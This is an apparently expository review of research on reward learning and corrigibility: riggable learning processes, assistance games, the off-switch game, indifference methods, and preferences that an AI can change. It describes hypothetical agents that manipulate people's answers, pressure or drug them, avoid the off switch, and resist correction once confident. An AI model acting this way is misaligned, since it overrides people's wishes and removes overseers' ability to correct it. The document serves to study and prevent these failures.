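| DD | 1.5R_D − 0.5R_B | −3.5 |

If the mother says "banker", BB and BD are equally likely, and the average of their functions is R_B, worth 10 points as before. If she says "doctor", the average is R_D. The construction works because each shift averages to zero before the child hears the answer, so the father's unheard answer makes no difference on average. In a riggable process, some of these averages are not zero, so the construction fails.

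The resulting functions are strange, since nobody in the family told the child to maximise 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D. Now suppose both parents write down their answers, the child chooses whose answer counts, and both answers are then revealed. The child now knows exactly which of the four environments it is in, so the averaging no longer works. Armstrong and colleagues restore it by adding twelve impossible environments, in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. The prior gives all sixteen environments the same probability, and the impossible ones cancel out, so the predictions stay correct.

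The equivalence should not reassure a designer much, because it also applies to the chess player, so throwing every game is the best policy under some uninfluenceable process. The theorem shows that one can describe an unriggable agent as if it were learning a fact, but that description may depend on a model of the world that nobody believes.

*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives a more intuitive version of the redescription and uses it to find a practical difference. In this version, a ghost with an opinion about the child's career possesses whichever parent the child asks. A child who can ask only one question can't tell whether there is a ghost or the parents answer independently, because each answer has a 50% chance in both cases.

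The two stories differ once the child learns something extra. Suppose it finds the father's diary and learns that he will say "doctor". If the parents are independent, the mother still has a 50% chance of saying "banker". Asking her is now worth 5.5 and asking him is worth 1, so the process has become riggable. If the child finds the ghost's diary instead, it learns what either parent will say, and it still gains nothing by choosing between them. A process that is unriggable but influenceable therefore depends on a coincidence between probabilities, which is usually destroyed by the kind of true information a household robot picks up all the time.

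### Giving up reward for certain

A riggable process can lead to behaviour that is bad by every standard the agent might adopt. To show this, Armstrong and colleagues go back to the child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and add a 1-point penalty for asking the mother under both reward functions.

| | Scored by R_B | Scored by R_D |
|---|---|---|
| asks the mother | 9 | 0 |
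| asks the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better in both columns, but the child's choice also determines which column applies. It will be a banker and score 9 if it asks the mother, or a doctor and score 1 if it asks the father. So it asks the mother, and would do so for any penalty below 9.

The article calls this *sacrificing reward with certainty*. One policy does this relative to another if its best possible outcome is worse than the other's worst under every reward function that the process could select. Shah's student sacrifices reward in this way when she spends today persuading her teacher to set a later deadline. If she couldn't change the deadline, she would start work today whatever the deadline was.

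An agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than another under every reward function. Call the better policy A and the worse one B. For each reward function, choose a threshold between B's best score and A's worst, so that A always scores above it and B always scores below it. Because the process is unriggable, the expected reward function is the same under both policies, and so is the average threshold. A therefore has the higher expected score, and an agent that maximises its expected score won't choose B.

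A riggable process does not always cause a sacrifice. Without the penalty, the child loses nothing by asking the mother, because R_B gives 10 points whomever it asks. However, the article proves that a *relabelling* can make any riggable process cause one. A relabelling swaps the reward functions for others while preserving their averages, so the agent learns from the same evidence in the same way but about different goals. Formally, ρ is riggable if and only if there is a relabelling σ for which the best policy under σ∘ρ, the relabelled process, sacrifices reward with certainty.

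The proof constructs the relabelling. If a process is riggable, there is a last point at which two actions, a and a′, lead to different expected reward functions. The relabelling makes every function give a′ exactly 1 point more than a. The function that a leads to now gives 1 for a and 2 for a′, while the function that a′ leads to gives −1 for a and 0 for a′. Every other course of action scores 0. The agent expects 1 point from a and 0 from a′, so it chooses a, although every function ranks a′ higher. The mother's penalty example has the same structure, with larger numbers. Conversely, relabelling an unriggable process leaves it unriggable, so it can never produce a sacrifice.

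The theorem means that a riggable learning process can't be trusted for general use. A designer who has found it harmless with one set of goals would need to check it again for the next. The theorem doesn't show how likely a sacrifice is with the rewards a designer has in mind.

### Asking what would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a way to turn any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. Suppose a designer tells an agent to maximise the reward function that someone wrote down and sealed in an envelope an hour ago. The agent cannot change what was written. If the designer instead says "the function that someone will write in an hour", the agent can write the function itself. The designer can prevent this by saying "the function that someone would have written in an hour if we hadn't turned you on". The agent can still write a message, but it learns nothing from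 that message about what the person would have written.

In general, the designer picks a *default policy* π, which the agent doesn't have to follow. For each environment μ, the correct reward function is the one that the original process would have selected if the agent had followed π:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h, ρ).

The right-hand side depends on the environment and the default, but not on what the agent actually does, so the new process meets the definition of uninfluenceable. The agent still has a reason to ask questions, because an honest answer may show it what it would have heard under the default, but it gains nothing by pressuring the person.

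This construction can fix methods that sound sensible but are riggable. In Armstrong's later variation on "Cake or Death", the agent meets two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. Once it is sure which guard is truthful, it plans to ask that guard and accept the answer. If it expects to hear "cake" but could score more with "death", it can put off becoming sure until it has gained control of the truthful guard. *Learning and manipulating learning* suggests a counterfactual version, in which the correct answer is what the truthful guard would have said if the agent had asked immediately.

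An appendix to the article gives an alternative, algebraic way to remove rigging. Whenever an action would shift the expected reward function, the designer adds a correction that cancels the shift. If the child's default is to ask the mother, who will say "banker", the expected function is R_B. Asking the father would change it to R_D, so the designer adds R_B − R_D. The child then ends up with R_D + R_B − R_D = R_B whichever parent it asks.

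The corrections can produce goals that nobody proposed. Suppose a household robot can settle on cooking, which is its default, or ask someone who is equally likely to say "cook" or "tidy". The correction for asking is half the cooking function minus half the tidying function. If the person then says "cook", the robot will maximise 1.5 times the cooking function minus 0.5 times the tidying function, so it loses points if the kitchen gets tidier. The counterfactual method uses only reward functions from the original process. Cancelling the shifts makes the process unriggable but not necessarily uninfluenceable, so it would not help with the chess player.

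### The gridworld experiment

The trained agents that avoided their parents or sought the more rewarding answer moved around a grid four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the middle row, with the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. The banker's money is one square to the north, and the doctor's stethoscope is one square to the south. The agent loses 0.1 points per move, and each career counts for half if the agent asks nobody.

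The researchers trained two kinds of agent by Q-learning. The standard agent, described above, obeys the first parent it asks. The counterfactual agent's default policy was to walk east to the mother, so its correct career was whichever one she would name. The researchers also judged both agents by the mother's answer.

| What the parents will say | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own measure | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
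|---|---|---|---|---|
| mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| both "doctor" | asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| independent answers | asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| the same answer, either equally likely | asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent takes four extra moves to hear an answer it could already predict. Going straight to the money would have been better under both careers, so the agent sacrifices reward with certainty, even without relabelling.

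The third row is the unriggable but influenceable case. The parents disagree half the time, and the standard agent then pursues the wrong career and scores −0.3. Walking straight to the money without asking either parent scores 4.9 on average by the mother's standard, twice what the agent gets by consulting the father. The counterfactual agent asks the mother first, but scores only 0.1 more than it would by asking nobody, because the walk to her uses up most of the value of her answer.

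One can work out all these scores by hand, so the experiment isn't a test of the theory in the usual sense. It shows instead that an ordinary training algorithm finds the bad policies by trial and error. Nobody programmed the agent to avoid its parents, and the parents were never dishonest or confused. The agent learned to avoid them because the rule that turned answers into reward functions was flawed.

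The experiment doesn't show how often a more realistic system would behave like this. The parents were two squares on a grid, and the researchers ran the training 1,000 times for each setup on a problem with only 36 states. They also built the agent's beliefs into those states, whereas a robot among people would have to learn how its behaviour affects their answers.

The comparison between the agents also depends on how the researchers defined "correct". They used the counterfactual agent's default policy, so that agent can't be wrong about the correct career. If they had made the father the default, the standard agent would have been right in the third row, with a true score of 5.2, but its true score in the first row would have fallen from 9.5 to −0.5.

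### What the counterfactual method costs

In the grid, the researchers could pick a parent as the default. For a household robot, an obvious default, doing nothing, would leave open whether to carry coffee past the laptop, because nobody would have told a robot that stayed in its box. In the discussion under *Reward function learning*, Armstrong prefers a default policy that only learns and never tries to maximise anything. Such a learner would have no reason to influence the answers, though he says that defining it is still a challenge. It could also ask leading questions, and the real robot would then pursue the answers those questions would have produced.

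The designer also has to define "asking" and "parent" in terms the robot can apply. In a grid, the robot asks by entering a square, but in a house, the designer has to decide whether a half-asleep mumble is an answer, or whether a recording of the mother counts as the mother. Armstrong and colleagues connect this to the symbol grounding problem, the question of how a program's symbols get their meaning, and leave it unsolved.

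Even with perfect definitions, an uninfluenceable learning process can still be bad. *Reward function learning* lists several examples. One never learns anything, another finds out what an adult wants and does the opposite, and a third asks an infant who answers at random. Each depends only on facts outside the agent's control, but those facts are the wrong ones or the agent misuses them.

A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* thinks this mathematical approach is most likely a dead end. The comment describes an agent with a fixed reward function that counts how often its teacher smiles. Its learning process is unriggable because there is nothing to learn, yet the agent has a strong motive to drug the teacher. The example is correct. An uninfluenceable process removes only the motive to manipulate people in order to change the reward function, so the agent can still have a motive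 to manipulate them in order to score well on the function it already has. To prevent that, the designer needs a reward function that gives weight to people's wishes about how the agent treats them.

The most serious drawback of a counterfactual agent is probably the loss of later corrections. Armstrong and his co-authors write that a learning process people can modify while the agent runs will "almost certainly be riggable". What people decide to change depends on what they see the agent do and what it tells them, so the agent can influence their decision. A counterfactual agent avoids this by treating a correction only as evidence of what people would have said under the default. If the designers later find that they chose a poor default, telling the agent so won't change its goal. They therefore have to settle everything important in advance, and the main reason for learning a reward function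 was that people are bad at this.

*Reward function learning* accepts that almost any process involving human feedback is riggable to some degree, and suggests that designers might tolerate a little rigging in return for other benefits. Armstrong and colleagues also propose looking for processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and modify. How much rigging is tolerable depends on the rewards as well as the probabilities. If the mother has a 51% chance of saying "banker" and the father 49%, the child gains only 0.18 points by choosing the mother, and a small penalty would deter it from doing so. If banking were worth 1,000 points instead of 10, the same difference of two percentage points would gain the child about 20 points.

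## Does treating the reward as a fixed fact about the person remove the incentive?

A designer who wants to rule out rigging entirely might use the assistance game, where the human knows the reward parameter θ from the start and the robot has to learn it. The robot cannot alter θ, so it seems to have nothing to gain by interfering. But Armstrong argues that real people don't know their own reward functions and that a robot can talk them into things, so in practice the robot may choose the reward it is supposed to be learning.

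### A drug that changes the answer

Defenders of assistance games reply that a Bayesian robot can't expect its actions to shift its estimate of a fixed fact in any particular direction, so it already follows Armstrong's rule of "conservation of expected ethics".

The two sides argued over an example in which a robot can give someone heroin. The robot thinks there is a probability of 0.4 that the person likes the drug. Taking it is worth 5 points to someone who likes it and −5 to someone who doesn't, and going without is worth 0. The robot also assumes that people report their preference correctly 80% of the time. If the person says "yes", the robot's estimate rises to

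(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.73.

If the person says "no", the robot's estimate falls to 0.14. The robot expects a "yes" 44% of the time, so on average its estimate stays at 0.44 × 0.73 + 0.56 × 0.14 = 0.4. Giving the drug without asking is worth −1 on average, while asking first and giving it only after a "yes" is worth about 1. The robot therefore has an incentive to ask and to get an honest answer.

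Now suppose everyone who takes the drug says "yes" afterwards. The robot's behavior depends on whether it knows this and how it interprets the answer.

| The robot | Chance of "yes" it predicts after giving the drug | Its estimate after "yes" | Value it assigns to giving the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| doesn't know that the drug affects answers | 44% | 0.73 | −1 |
| knows, and allows for it | 100% | 0.40 | −1 |
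| knows, but still applies the 80% rule | 100% | 0.73 | 2.3 |

Only the third robot gives the drug. It can also do so repeatedly, since a second forced "yes" would raise its estimate to 0.91 and a third to 0.98. The first robot can still be wrong. If the person takes the drug for some other reason and then says "yes", it will believe them and may supply more. But it would not give the drug to get that answer, because it doesn't foresee the effect.

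The third robot has two contradictory models of the same person, one for predicting answers and one for interpreting them. Defenders say that nobody working on inverse reinforcement learning has proposed such an agent. They think a robot either doesn't know it can influence an answer, and so has no reason to try, or does know, and so will discount the answer.

### Where a second model could come from

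This reply is fair as a point about the theory, since an assistance game contains only one model of the human, but it is less convincing about what engineers might build. As Everitt and colleagues point out, the robot never observes the true reward, so it can't learn from data how a person's answers depend on it. The designer has to supply that rule. But the robot can learn from data what people say in different situations. An engineer who trained a good predictor of people's answers and kept a simple Boltzmann rule for interpreting them would have built the third robot by accident. The engineer could detect the mistake by checking whether the average of the robot's predicted future estimates equals its present estimate.

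A robot with a single, consistent model can also manipulate people if the model is wrong. Critics of assistance games describe a robot that builds houses. If it builds honestly, the house is flawless 80% of the time and the person approves it, which is worth 10 points. Otherwise the person rejects it, which is worth 0. The robot can instead hide any flaws. It thinks the person either hates this, so that approving a house built this way is worth −100, or enjoys being manipulated, so that approving it is worth 11. The robot assumes that the person is perfectly rational and would reject the house if they minded.

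Suppose both possibilities are equally likely and the robot has three houses to build. Building all of them honestly is worth 24 points on average. Hiding flaws in the first house to see how the person reacts is worth 5.5 for that house. The robot expects to know after that which method the person prefers, which makes each remaining house worth 9.5 on average, for a total of 24.5. Since this is more than 24, the robot hides flaws in the first house. A real person can't see the flaws and approves the house, so the robot concludes that they enjoy being manipulated. It then hides flaws in the other two houses as well, and loses 300 points across all three if the person in fact hates being manipulated.

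This robot never expected to push its estimate in either direction. It ran an experiment that it judged would be informative and have little downside. Treating the reward as fixed removed the motive for rigging, but the robot still manipulated the person because its model of the human was wrong.

### People who can be talked into things

Armstrong also argues that a robot can satisfy the defenders' condition and still choose the person's reward. The best coffee delivery is worth 3 points under the "careful" reward function and 6 under the "quick" one. Suppose a careful person will start acting like a quick one if the robot pressures them. No reward function that depends only on coffee, steps and laptops explains both kinds of behaviour.

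The robot could treat the behaviour under pressure as a mistake. But as the impossibility result about planners and rewards showed, it can't learn from behaviour alone which choices are mistakes. It could instead treat everything the person does as rational and infer a compound reward function:

R(θ″) = I · R(quick) + (1 − I) · R(careful),

where I is 1 if the robot has applied pressure and 0 if it hasn't. On this account, the person has always wanted careful service when left alone and quick service when pressured. That is a fixed fact, and the robot can't change it. But pressuring the person now earns 6 points and leaving them alone earns 3, so the robot applies pressure. Similarly, if someone says at gunpoint that they are perfectly happy, a robot that assumes people are always rational may conclude that they like being threatened.

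The compound function isn't unique. The person chooses after the robot has or hasn't applied pressure, so multiplying either half by a positive number doesn't change those choices. Tripling the careful half makes leaving the person alone worth 9 points, and the robot no longer applies pressure. The person's behaviour fits both versions, so the robot's decision depends on its prior. A designer could scale the halves to be equally valuable, but would first have to identify which reward functions are compounds. The mathematics doesn't help, because the plain careful function can also be written as a mixture of two compound ones.

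A better model would keep θ fixed and add a hidden mental state that the robot can affect. Pressure would change the person's mental state and therefore their answers, but not their preferences. The second robot in the table reasons about the drug this way. The original assistance game doesn't include such a state, because both players see everything except θ. Adding one also requires a theory of how preferences and mental states together produce answers, which people on both sides of the dispute consider very difficult to write.

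The defenders are therefore right that a robot with a correct and consistent model has no reason to rig its estimate. But the model has to account for how the robot's manipulation affects the person's answers, and treating θ as fixed doesn't guarantee that.

### Why an uncertain robot accepts correction

Uncertainty about the reward may also give a robot a reason to let people stop it. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Hadfield-Menell describes the *off-switch game*, which he developed with Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell. In the game, a robot can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action to a person, who allows it or switches the robot off.

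Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 points to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, proposing the action is worth 6, because the person will block it when it is bad. If the person misjudges with probability e, proposing is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting as long as e is below 40%. With these payoffs, the robot defers whenever the person's error rate is lower than the probability that the action is bad. If the robot's estimate that the action is good rises to 95%, it defers only to people who misjudge less than 5% of the time.

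Sometimes this is what a designer would want. Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a self-driving car. Its passenger may need time to work out what is happening on the road, and may make a worse choice than the car's best guess. He and Smitha Milli studied a repeated version of the game, in which a person recommended one of ten actions each round and the robot could ignore the advice. The robot did better than a purely obedient one if it knew all the features that mattered to the person. Irrelevant features did no lasting harm, because the robot eventually ruled them out. But when important features were missing, the robot could become confidently wrong, and it sometimes disobeyed in the first round. Hadfield-Menell adds that when a choice looks bad to the robot, it can't always tell whether the person has made a mistake or cares about something the robot has left out.

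Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error can have the same effect. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The programmer has a 10% chance of having made a sign error that makes the robot value the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

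The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person says, because it believes the action is worth either 2 or 54. In 5% of games, the person loses 50 points as a result, an average loss of 2.5 points per game. They can win at most 2 points in each of the other games, so their expected score is negative whatever they do. An off switch worth 0 doesn't help, because the robot believes the risky action is worth more. The robot is uncertain about θ, as the theory recommends, but it treats the formula containing the error as certain.

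Carey then has the robot obey the off switch automatically. The person recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown if the robot does anything else. A working robot earns 1 point and a faulty one shuts down and earns 0, for an average of 0.9. However, if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the switch, it takes that route and the expected score is negative again. Carey accepts that uncertainty is enough when the prior and the reward function are free of errors. But an off switch is meant for cases where something has gone wrong, so he wants it to depend on one small module that programmers can check rather than the robot's whole model of human preferences.

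A correction can also contain too little information. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves this for a robot that interprets people as if they were acting alone. If every action that is best for one goal is also best for another, seeing the person take one of those actions can't make the robot certain of the first goal, even if the person is perfectly rational. For example, suppose a robot thinks there is a 90% chance that someone is indifferent between routes and a 10% chance that they are careful. A careful person always takes the long route, and an indifferent one takes it half the time. After seeing the person take the long route, the robot raises its estimate of "careful" only to 18%.

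### What happens when the uncertainty runs out

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a related dispute between CHAI, Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley, and MIRI, an organisation associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky. It gives the example of an AI system that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. The system would ask people which colour they prefer, but not whether they want the paperclips at all.

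According to the argument about *fully updated deference*, an uncertain robot has a reason to listen to people, but not necessarily to let them take over. Suppose acting on its present guess is worth 5 points to the robot. If it switches itself off, people will do the job themselves, which is worth 7 points. If it watches them until it knows what they want and then does the job, that is worth 9. The last option is worth the most, so the robot has a reason to avoid being switched off before it has finished learning. Once it has learned everything it can from people, it learns nothing new from their objections and stops deferring.

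This may be acceptable if the robot has reached the right conclusion by then. Some critics say the argument unreasonably demands that a robot keep deferring after it has correctly worked out what people want. The danger is that a robot with the wrong candidate reward functions or the wrong human model will eventually become just as confident as a correct one, and resist correction just as firmly. Keeping the robot permanently uncertain doesn't solve the problem. If it believes it can't learn anything more about the right goal from what people do, it has no reason to listen to them.

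### Learning how people want the robot to behave

Christiano's remedy for the delivery robot, learning how people want it to behave, might also work here. Suppose the careful person in the kitchen dislikes being pressured and loses 4 points when it happens. Pressuring them is then worth 2 points instead of 6, so the robot leaves them alone.

But the preference only subtracts from the reward for applying pressure. If the person loses 2 points by being pressured, and the net gain is still 4, the robot goes ahead. The robot must also learn the size of this penalty from people it can influence, and someone who has given in to pressure may say afterwards that they didn't mind. The house-building robot was trying to learn this kind of preference when it went wrong. Armstrong objects that a robot with a motive to manipulate answers about the task would have the same motive to manipulate answers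 about its conduct.

This approach also requires more effort from people. Hadfield-Menell notes that working out what one wants takes time and can be psychologically taxing, so a robot should limit how much guidance it seeks.

### Making the robot indifferent

Other methods adjust the robot's rewards to make it indifferent to certain events. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) distinguishes indifference from ignorance, where the agent behaves as if an event were certain not to happen, and from the uncertainty used in assistance games. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) compares several indifference methods using the example of a robot at a concert.

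The robot first works at the door, where it gives wristbands to people who are old enough to drink. Half the visitors are adults, and the robot can judge this correctly from their appearance two thirds of the time. It loses 1 point if it asks for ID. A human checks 1% of the visitors whose ID the robot hasn't checked, corrects any mistake and takes 1 point off the robot for it. Later the robot works at the bar, where it gains 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without.

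The robot scores about 0.50 per visitor if it gives wristbands only to people who look like adults, and 0.99 if it gives one to everybody, because it can sell more drinks later. The wristbands were supposed to show whom the robot should serve, but it hands them out to get the answer that gives it a higher score.

A counterfactual reward, as described in the last section, would depend on whether the visitor would have received a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. Armstrong and O'Rourke's alternatives use the human's random checks instead. In one, the robot gains or loses points for serving a drink, depending on the result of that check, but only if a human has checked the visitor. The robot can't influence who is checked and often doesn't know who has been, so it has to treat each visitor as someone who might have been checked. This keeps real people in control, whereas the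 counterfactual method relies on a decision nobody made.

Another version cancels all rewards, at the door and at the bar, unless a human checks the visitor. The robot then acts as if a human will always check. Similarly, if someone betting on a coin received a fixed payment whenever it landed heads, they would bet as if heads were impossible, because their bet would affect their winnings only on tails. Indifference can therefore produce the same behaviour as ignorance, provided the robot can't influence the event it ignores.

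The compensation method from Armstrong's 2015 paper works here too. When the robot moves from the door to the bar, a correction takes away what it expects to earn from drinks, so it gains nothing from extra wristbands. But the robot also loses nothing by deleting the correction, so it has no reason to keep it. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a slight change to the formula that would make the robot less likely to delete the correction.

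A designer can use these methods without understanding the robot's whole reward function. But the methods still require a good definition of the event, such as a valid ID check, and they don't give the robot an incentive to help people correct it.

Carey tested a simple form of compensation in his game, giving the robot as much reward for shutting down as it expected from continuing after it reached the switch. If avoiding the switch slightly reduced its reward, the faulty robot let the person shut it down. If avoiding the switch slightly increased its reward, perhaps because the robot could reuse its parts, it avoided the switch. If the robot were exactly indifferent, its choice would be undefined. The person could break the tie, but would have to do so every time the switch was available, because shutting down would always be tied with the best alternative.

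### Drawing the causes

Everitt and colleagues look for designs that give the robot no reason to interfere, however capable it is. They use *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows connect the robot's decisions, its rewards and other facts about the world. The robot can gain by influencing something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions to that thing and on to a reward. If every chain from a person's answer to a reward passes through the robot's later actions, the robot can gain from the answer only by learning from it.

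Assistance games use a design called *direct learning*. The robot's rewards depend on the person's true reward function, and the person's answers are evidence about that function. The design assumes that the robot's actions cannot affect the true function, so the robot gains nothing by trying to change it. Its only reason to influence an answer is to make it more informative, if three further assumptions hold: the answer does not directly change the world, it does not directly affect the reward, and the true reward function carries no information about how the world will change.

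These assumptions can fail. For example, if the person says "short route" and then moves the laptop out of the way, the answer has changed the world, which could give the robot an incentive to elicit it. A robot seeking informative answers may also go too far, and Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. They also warn that direct learning is very sensitive to the prior and the human model, and that the Boltzmann-rational model doesn't cover answers the robot has tampered with. The diagram makes the defenders' case precise, but the missing arrow is still an assumption about people.

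Everitt and colleagues also suggest combining direct or counterfactual learning with the kind of agent that ignores future changes. The robot would plan for what it might learn about the person but assume that its method of learning will never change. It would then have no reason to resist if the designers replaced a faulty human model, even if it had already become certain of the wrong reward function. The designers could also stop the learning altogether and give the robot a reward function of their choice.

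This addresses Carey's worry more directly than uncertainty does, because the robot doesn't need to be uncertain about its model to let people replace it. But the robot won't seek corrections, just as the earlier agent reached the user's square only because it was on the way, so the designers have to notice the error themselves. Everitt and colleagues also note that both kinds of learning can require a lot of computation, and they leave turning these designs into practical algorithms and testing them where tampering is possible to later work.

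## What should the robot aim at if the interaction changes the person's preferences?

The assistance game assumes that nothing the robot does can change what the person really wants. A robot that chooses someone's films or talks to them every day for years will probably change what they want, even if nobody designed it to. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food.

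Both requests may be sincere, but the assistant can't follow both. Asking more questions won't settle which to follow, because the assistant already knows what Alice wanted then and what she wants now. It may also have caused the change. If its designers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than reminding her to eat well. Alice would then be sincerely satisfied with a result that would have horrified her at the start. Personalising the assistant doesn't avoid the problem because, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes, a personalised assistant targets the user's current preferences and makes no allowance for change.

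### A reward function that can change

Carroll and colleagues model such cases with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP). An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the probability of each next state, and one reward function. A DR-MDP has a reward function R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}; θ) for every possible value of θ, and θ can change from one step to the next. It stands for the person's whole state of mind, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The rule for what happens next is

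T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t),

which gives the probability of the next situation and the next state of mind together. An action can therefore change the world, the person or both.

In the assistance game, θ was fixed, so every step had one correct score. When θ can change, the same step can have several, and the designer has to decide which θ to put into the reward function. A robot that tracks θ perfectly can predict how the person will react, but that doesn't determine which reactions should count. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

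Suppose a household robot chooses what to put on the screen for 20 evenings. The person values programme A at 6 points an evening and programme B at 4. After five evenings of B, the value of A permanently falls to 2 and the value of B rises to 9. Without the robot, the person would watch A every evening and these values would never change. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives the robot might have, and the table shows the result of applying each one to this example.

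| Objective | Values used to score an evening | A every evening | B every evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | those the person holds that evening | 120 | 155 |
| Final reward | those the person holds at the end | 120 | 180 |
| Initial reward | those the person holds at the start | 120 | 80 |
| Natural shifts reward | those the person would have held that evening without the robot | 120 | 80 |
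| Constrained real-time reward | those the person holds that evening, but the robot may not alter how they develop | 120 | forbidden |
| Myopic reward | those the person holds that evening, with no thought for later ones | 6 on the first evening | 4 on the first evening |
| Privileged reward | one set of values that the designer picks | 120 (old values) or 40 (new) | 80 (old values) or 180 (new) |
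| ParetoUD | all of them, and each must do at least as well as without the robot | allowed | forbidden |

The figure of 155 comes from five evenings at 4 points and fifteen at 9. The numbers in the table are the same whatever B is, but most people would call the change education if B is an introduction to opera and manipulation if B is a run of conspiracy videos. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, where a different story can reverse people's intuitions without changing the mathematics. It may therefore be impossible to determine the right objective from the model alone.

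### How each objective fails

Real-time reward seems natural because it scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning in effect use this objective, since each click reflects the user's state of mind at the time. In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. The first exposure scores −100 because Bob doesn't want it. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later exposure scores 100, and the total reward is positive from the third exposure on.

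They prove a general version for a person with two possible reward functions and a change that cannot be undone. If the average reward after the change exceeds the best possible average without it, then a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. In the example, the averages are 9 and 6. The robot does better with A over eight evenings, by 48 points to 47, but better with B over nine, by 56 to 54.

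Changing the robot's planning horizon removes some motives for influence and creates others. A myopic robot would show A every evening, but a short horizon also favors influence that has an immediate benefit. Clickbait, for example, gets attention now but reduces the user's trust later, so a system that considers only the next click will choose it every time, while one that looks further ahead will avoid it. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

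Final reward gives no weight to the earlier self's preferences, and a system with this objective would convert Bob even if it had only one step to do so. Its rationale is that people judge best in retrospect. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the usual way of training language models on human feedback (RLHF), because people judge a response after reading it. If the response flatters them or hides something from them, that has already affected their judgement.

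Optimizing the initial reward seems safer, because the robot gains nothing from creating new wants. But it holds people to whatever they wanted when the robot learned their reward function. The person in the example never gets to hear opera, even if they would have been glad they did. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, and pulls him back if he starts to lose interest. Learning the function again every year may not help, because Bob will say each time that he wants more conspiracy theories.

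Aiming at the initial reward can also drive a person's preferences away from where they started. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he succeeds. He then finds that he hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have wanted it to.

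Natural shifts reward takes into account that people's preferences would change even without the robot. Suppose 30% of people like this one would have come to love B on their own by the sixth evening. From then on, B counts for 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.5 points and A for 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. The robot therefore shows B to everyone, and after five evenings it has made the 70% who would never have changed on their own love B too. Constrained real-time reward prevents this by requiring people's preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the robot. But the robot would then have to let the same 30% come to love B even if B were conspiracy videos. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only optimal policy under this constraint is to do nothing.

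A designer who uses a privileged reward decides which values are right. One way to do this, proposed by Evans and others, is to correct a person's choices for known biases. Whether the robot aims at the right thing then depends on the designer's decision. The poet's case can still arise, because serving the chosen values may lead the person to abandon them.

### A policy that no version of the person objects to

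Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD themselves. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π, scored throughout by the values θ, and let π_noop be the policy of doing nothing. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ the person could reach.

Among the policies that pass, the robot picks one that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version of the person without being worse for another. Under this rule, the robot may influence the person, but every version of the person must do at least as well as if the robot had never existed.

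In the example, the original self loses 2 points each evening the robot shows B instead of A, so the robot is not allowed to show B even once. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that doing nothing always passes the test, so the rule would probably recommend it often. Carroll and colleagues accept that this is the main drawback. They suggest that if no useful action passes, designers might ask whether to build the system at all.

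The rule can also be too permissive. Suppose the robot finds a programme C worth 7 to the original self and 3 to the converted one. Six evenings of B and fourteen of C score 122 by the original values, compared with 120 for doing nothing, and 96 by the new values, compared with 40. This policy passes and is Pareto efficient, even though it includes the five evenings of B that convert the person. Because the rule compares the policy only with doing nothing, a robot that is useful enough in other ways can change someone against their original wishes and still pass. The benefit from C doesn't make the change itself acceptable unless the reward function includes a penalty for being changed.

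All eight calculations assume the robot knows every reward function and how each action affects it. Carroll and colleagues consider this a strength of their argument because it means better learning would not remove the disagreement between a person's earlier and later selves.

### What would have happened anyway

Most proposals for separating acceptable from unacceptable influence begin with a baseline. Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the sequence θ_0, θ_1, θ_2, … from those under π_noop. This definition excludes changes that come with age or from friends.

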